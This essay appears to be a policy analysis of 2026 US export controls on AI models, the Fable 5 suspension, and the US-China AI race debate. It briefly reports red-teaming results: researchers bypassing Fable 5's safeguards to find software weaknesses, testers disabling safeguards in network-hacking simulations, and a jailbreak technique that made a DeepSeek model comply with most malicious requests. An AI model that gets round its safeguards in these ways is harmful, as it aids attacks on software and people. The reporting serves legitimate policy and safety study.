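Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter from Commerce gave no details of its security concern. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify weaknesses in software. What followed is disputed. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic called the finding narrow. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that several weaker models could identify the same weaknesses, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If so, the government had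 cut foreigners off from a capability they could already get elsewhere, but the only published tests are Anthropic's.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds Commerce gave. The 2018 act allows interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" essential to national security. BIS may also require a licence for exports that could reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. That second power applies only to particular countries, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds to restrict all foreigners.

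The government also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one. The House had passed a bill that January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible on its face but thought it fitted weights much better than remote use. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

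Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26, for Mythos 5 only, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models. Lutnick attributed the decision to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

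Commentators disagreed about whether the June order was the first export control on an AI model. Graylin and Rosenwasser said it was. Chris McGuire, who had worked on the chip controls under Biden, told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that Commerce had regulated model exports before. They were talking about different things. In January 2020, BIS restricted one narrow kind of AI software, for analysing satellite and aerial images. In January 2025, it adopted the first control on the weights of general-purpose models but never enforced it. The June order was the first such control to take practical effect, and the first to cover the use of a running model as well as copies of it. Rozenshtein correctly called it the first *enforced* control on access to a model, although he wrongly says Trump rescinded the Diffusion Rule as soon as he returned to office.

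### Hao's forecasts by late 2026

Hao expected export controls to worsen relations with Beijing, and in the dispute over chips they did. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the list. Ten days later China announced sweeping licence requirements for rare earths, metals needed to make electronics and weapons. After Trump and Xi met that October, each side agreed to suspend its measure for a year, which showed that Beijing could win concessions from Washington.

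The evidence on models is weaker. On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models and AI agents, and told companies to register these exports in the meantime. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies in AI, Biomedicine and Solar* (2026) reported that the limit for models would be 2 trillion parameters, so Beijing had also chosen a proxy. The draft exempts models that are already open and offers automatic licences for future open releases.

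This could be a response to the June order, but the registration requirement also applies when the owner of a Chinese technology becomes foreign. Beijing may simply want to keep valuable companies at home, and might have acted the same way without an American example.

Her forecast about evasion has proved the most accurate, and the evidence again comes from chips. Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips rented them abroad. CSIS cited a projection that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts of data-center capacity in Malaysia by 2027. The November 2026 rule addressed this by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to data centers in any country that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. BIS also began requiring licences for most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that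 buyers there would pass the chips on. Rasser and Wolf had pointed out the gap in cloud services in December 2022, almost four years before the rule. The only control on models to take effect was in force for eighteen days, which left little time for anyone to evade it.

The harm to American innovation is real but hard to measure. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, and for two weeks the order barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the company's own best model. A permanent rule of that kind would be very damaging. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the day after the order, which Graylin and Rosenwasser call a response. Z.ai must have started building the model before the order, but the order gave it a selling point. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity* that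 allied governments now have to plan for the possibility of losing access to American models within days.

Harm to research exchange is the least certain effect of the two model controls. Both the American rules and the Chinese draft exclude technology already public in academic papers. If joint research has declined, tariffs, visas and the chip dispute are more likely causes than these controls, which barely operated.

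Chinese developers meanwhile kept improving their models. In July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and planned to publish its weights within two weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers compared its hacking ability with that of the leading closed models. In a 32-step simulation of a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would have seen a smaller gap.

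Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers choose among many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026. The 61 percent figure overstates their share of the whole market, because large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But by late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and they trailed the best American models by months.

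Controls on closed American models can't keep an ability from China for much longer than that. McGuire thinks a lead is still worth protecting because it gives Washington time to write careful domestic rules instead of sending hurried letters.

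## The dispute over the race and whom it serves, 2024 to 2026

The value of protecting a months-long lead depends partly on what China is trying to do. Since 2024, many American officials and executives have described the contest as a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Critics answered that China had not entered this race, and that American companies promoted the story because it got them what they wanted from Washington. The second claim doesn't depend on the first, since companies could exploit the race even if China had entered it.

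### What China is aiming for

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued in a May 2025 paper that the race was "the most dangerous fiction". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

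In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), written for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, accept that the two countries will go on competing in AI but dispute that Beijing has made AGI a national goal. They found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and they say most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close and think current methods probably won't be enough to reach it.

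China's plans mostly bear them out. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 focuses on getting people and companies to use AI, with targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation from May 2026, notes that the initiative does not mention AGI. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, mentions it cautiously, saying China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Beijing also has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a state program on the American model would need.

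The Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI", so an official who uses it may just mean a chatbot that can do many things. The Politburo used the term in April 2023, when it called for attention to the technology's development and risks.

Money is a better guide, but Transformer oddly compares the roughly $2 billion raised by the Chinese company Zhipu with the $13 billion Microsoft put into OpenAI, which leaves out China's largest technology companies. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI its main objective. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have stated the same ambition. American companies are spending far more, but some Chinese companies clearly want to build AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke make a stronger case about the Chinese government.

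The evidence that China is pursuing AGI is mixed. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must master core AI technologies, including advanced chips and basic software. A government that only wanted to protect its factories from American export controls would also seek self-reliance, so this is weak evidence of interest in AGI. But chips bought for industry can also be used to develop AGI. Beijing also has a government-backed institute for general AI, which suggests interest in AGI by a different route. Its director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks a system has to act in the physical world.

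Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China was not obviously racing, "at any rate in public", and that neither country had the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The comparison with nuclear controls was already becoming outdated after Washington's June order and Beijing's own draft controls on models, but the conclusion about racing seems right. Public evidence suggests that Beijing wants AI used across the economy and a supply chain that Washington can't cut, and that it leaves AGI largely to companies. This evidence would not reveal a secret program, and a plan published in March 2026 may no longer reflect what Chinese leaders think, given the models released since.

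### The case for a lead

Some advocates of racing don't claim to know what China wants. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of their argument in June 2024 in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), but he thought the United States should prepare for an all-out Chinese effort.

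He argues that a country with superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, could run billions of automated scientists and do decades of military research in a few years. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when American-led forces had technology some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. They destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have an equally lopsided result, and might even let the leading country destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before they could be used.

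He argued that China could catch up once its leaders took AGI seriously. It could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, though Huawei's gave only a third to a half as much performance per dollar. It had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. American laboratories had better training methods, but he considered their security so poor that China could steal the methods.

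Finally, he argues that a large lead leaves time for safety. A country two years ahead can stop for six months during a dangerous period to make sure its systems are under control, but a country only two months ahead can't, because its rival would overtake it. He dismisses a treaty as fanciful, since each side would have too much to gain by breaking it.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the leading country would behave as he hopes. A government that wins a race for dominance might not use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. China might attack rather than let the United States get that far ahead. They also point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

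Aschenbrenner's account has another problem. If Chinese leaders had not yet recognized the importance of AGI, an American race to build it could well alert them. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction of a race dangerous largely because it could come true in this way. Aschenbrenner expected better models and soaring revenues to alert China's leaders whatever the United States did, which is plausible. But a government that recognizes AI's importance can still choose between applying it and trying to build superintelligence first, and it is more likely to try to build superintelligence first if it expects the winner to dominate it.

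### Anthropic's two scenarios

On May 14, 2026, Anthropic published the paper *2028*, a more guarded case for a lead. The paper cautions that the word "race" can suggest a finish line, after which one side has won for good, an objection also made by critics writing in Lawfare. Anthropic still uses the word, describing the contest as largely "a race for compute", meaning computing power. The paper describes two possible scenarios for 2028, when the company expects AI to be transforming economies and armies.

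In the first scenario, Washington has closed the gaps in the chip controls and made "distillation attacks" much harder. In these attacks, Chinese developers use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't match 2028 American models until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and Washington can use its advantage to press Beijing to cooperate on safety.

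In the second scenario, Washington has left gaps in its controls or loosened them, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing compensates by adopting them faster, in both the economy and the armed forces. Its hackers get further into American infrastructure, while Huawei and Alibaba supply cheap AI data centers to much of the developing world. Authoritarian governments then have a large say in the rules for AI.

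Anthropic's paper pairs strict controls with a large American lead and weak controls with a small one. It leaves out the possibility Hao had warned of, that strict controls would do harm and the lead would be small anyway. She was writing about controls on models, while the paper is mainly about chips, so their positions are not exact opposites. But Anthropic also asked Washington to help keep Chinese laboratories away from American models. Four weeks later, the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

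Which combination is more likely depends on how far better methods can make up for a shortage of chips. Anthropic thinks not very far, because researchers find better methods through experiments, which need chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Yet after more than three years of chip controls, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months". It blames smuggling, chips rented abroad and distillation. All three happen, but every control has gaps, so this explanation could excuse almost any disappointing result. Still, if Anthropic is right about what has kept Chinese developers close, the American lead should grow over the next year or two, because BIS restricted the renting of chips abroad in November 2026.

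ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, disputes Anthropic's assumptions about speed. Anthropic says a government could deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". Ding, who has studied how earlier technologies spread, found that electricity took decades to change armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, since the share of Chinese businesses using cloud computing is half the American figure. If AI's effects take ten years or more to arrive, a lead of 12 to 24 months matters much less, and the risk that export controls will push China to build its own chip industry matters more.

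This point is strong for economies and most of what armies do, but weaker for hacking, where an attacker can use a new model the day it is ready. Ding also mocks Anthropic for moving its forecast for transformative AI from 2026 or 2027 to 2028, but the paper's forecast is that such systems will *have arrived* by 2028, which is consistent with the earlier dates.

On safety, Anthropic cites tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is a good reason to worry about who can use Chinese models, but it does not show that a bigger American lead would make anyone more careful. Ding is unconvinced that it would, and thinks tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China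 on safety.

### What the companies wanted

Anthropic is one of many companies that have used the race to argue for a policy, and Transformer's investigation collects examples. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risks. The article discloses this, along with the foundation's funding of CSET and RAND, two of the institutions it credits with shaping Biden's policy, and a past $30 million grant to OpenAI. Because the article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote with Transformer's editor and others, it is not independent support for his view of China. It also wrongly dates the control on model weights to October 2022 instead of January 2025. Its evidence on lobbying is sounder, because most of it comes from public documents and statements.

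One of its examples predates ChatGPT. In 2017, according to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

By 2024 companies were citing competition with China mainly to argue against regulation. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Anthropic judged, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest models regardless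 of how they were used, so the argument about China may not have determined his decision.

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration its proposals for a national AI plan. It mentioned China more than 30 times, and Transformer found that it invoked China in every proposal. OpenAI would benefit from all of its requests, which otherwise have little in common. It wanted faster construction of data centers, more government use of AI, relief from state laws and the right to train on copyrighted material. Without such access to data, it wrote, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI".

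Nvidia and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions about export controls on chips. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and said America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, agreed that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump days before the administration dropped its block on H20 chip sales to China in July 2025. Phenomenal World (2025) argued that the policy changed partly because American technology companies had reached the limit of what they could earn under the controls.

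Nvidia defines winning by whose products the world uses, and Anthropic mainly by who has the most capable model. Each definition suits the company's business. Nvidia loses sales when Washington restricts chip exports, while Anthropic doesn't sell its models in China and competes elsewhere with cheap Chinese ones. Aschenbrenner also had something to gain. Soon after his essay, he started an investment fund, now worth more than $1.5 billion, that invests in chips, energy and data centers. These interests don't show which company is right. Beijing's reluctance to let Chinese companies buy the H200 counts against Nvidia's position, since a country can't become dependent on chips it declines to buy. The small American lead is awkward for Anthropic's position.

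Hao's picture of 2023 needs revising. When California's legislature passed rules on frontier models, OpenAI and Google, two of the companies she thought could gain from such rules, opposed them alongside Meta. She was right that fear of China would be useful to these companies, but they used it mostly to avoid regulation, nearly the opposite of what she had described.

She also wrote that fear of dangerous AI had merged with fear of China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), by the China specialist Paul Triolo, dates the merger earlier. In his account, officials' general worry in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed to China, which helped produce the first chip controls. If so, the merger was well under way before anyone in government proposed restricting models.

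### Racing and safety rules at home

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025) examines the argument that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University and is affiliated with Yale, calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice." He says it holds only if a lead gained by deregulating will last, safety rules slow developers down a lot, and the extra speed brings more security than the lost oversight would have.

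He rejects all of them. The measured gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, so a country that drops its rules gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage. Good rules can reduce uncertainty and help companies plan. A country without them is more exposed, first to hacking and disinformation, then to biological weapons, and eventually to systems that nobody can control.

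The first of these arguments is the best supported, although the 9 and 2 percent figures come from a ranking based on users' preferences between answers, which may miss differences on harder tasks. Aschenbrenner would add that a few months could be decisive at the critical moment. The claim that rules help innovation has weaker support, because much of the research Abiri cites for it concerns environmental regulation. The effects of a rule that makes cars cleaner may not predict those of a rule that delays a model.

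The race argument has had mixed success against safety rules. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and its supporters ran advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That September California enacted a milder successor to SB 1047. The new law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic supported it even though the company also believes in the contest with China.

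The argument may also have weakened the case for safety in China. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people there to argue for safeguards. This is one person's remark, but it fits the prediction in Abiri's title.

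### Hao's later views and the essay's reception

Hao returned to the subject in *Empire of AI*, her May 2025 book, which compares AI companies to colonial empires. In The Diplomat's *Why AI Companies Are Modern Day Empires* (2025), the comparison is that empires justified taking land and labor by citing the need to defeat an evil rival, and that AI companies "often deliberately evoke China as the evil empire" to justify gathering more talent, labor and intellectual property.

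She went further in a late 2025 podcast interview, Analyse Asia's *The AI Industry Is Building Modern Empires with Karen Hao*, describing the chip controls as a form of regulation that had forced Chinese companies to find more efficient methods. She thought this disproved the idea that regulation prevents innovation. She also said she was "definitely not an expert on the China AI ecosystem" and recommended other reporters. Scarcity probably did push Chinese developers towards efficiency, but that doesn't mean they would have built worse models with more chips, and DeepSeek's founder plainly wanted more of them.

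In 2026 Hao told Giussani, in *Toppling the AI Empire*, that China was "a card that Silicon Valley has played for a decade", and that the results had consistently been the opposite of what it promised. Silicon Valley had said that American technology would dominate if Washington left American companies alone and restricted Chinese ones. Instead, she said, TikTok had become the most popular social media platform and Chinese open models were spreading. The models support her point, but TikTok is a poor example because it has fewer users than Facebook or Instagram and became popular before the chip controls existed. Silicon Valley was also divided over restricting China, as Nvidia's lobbying shows. In the interview Hao presented China as the companies' argument against regulation, and did not return to her earlier suspicion that they wanted rules on frontier models.

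Hao's essay has played little part in the later dispute. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, Transformer, and Ding do not mention it, although they share some of its conclusions. Ó hÉigeartaigh came to the subject through research on the dangers of frontier AI, which Hao's essay had treated as a distraction.
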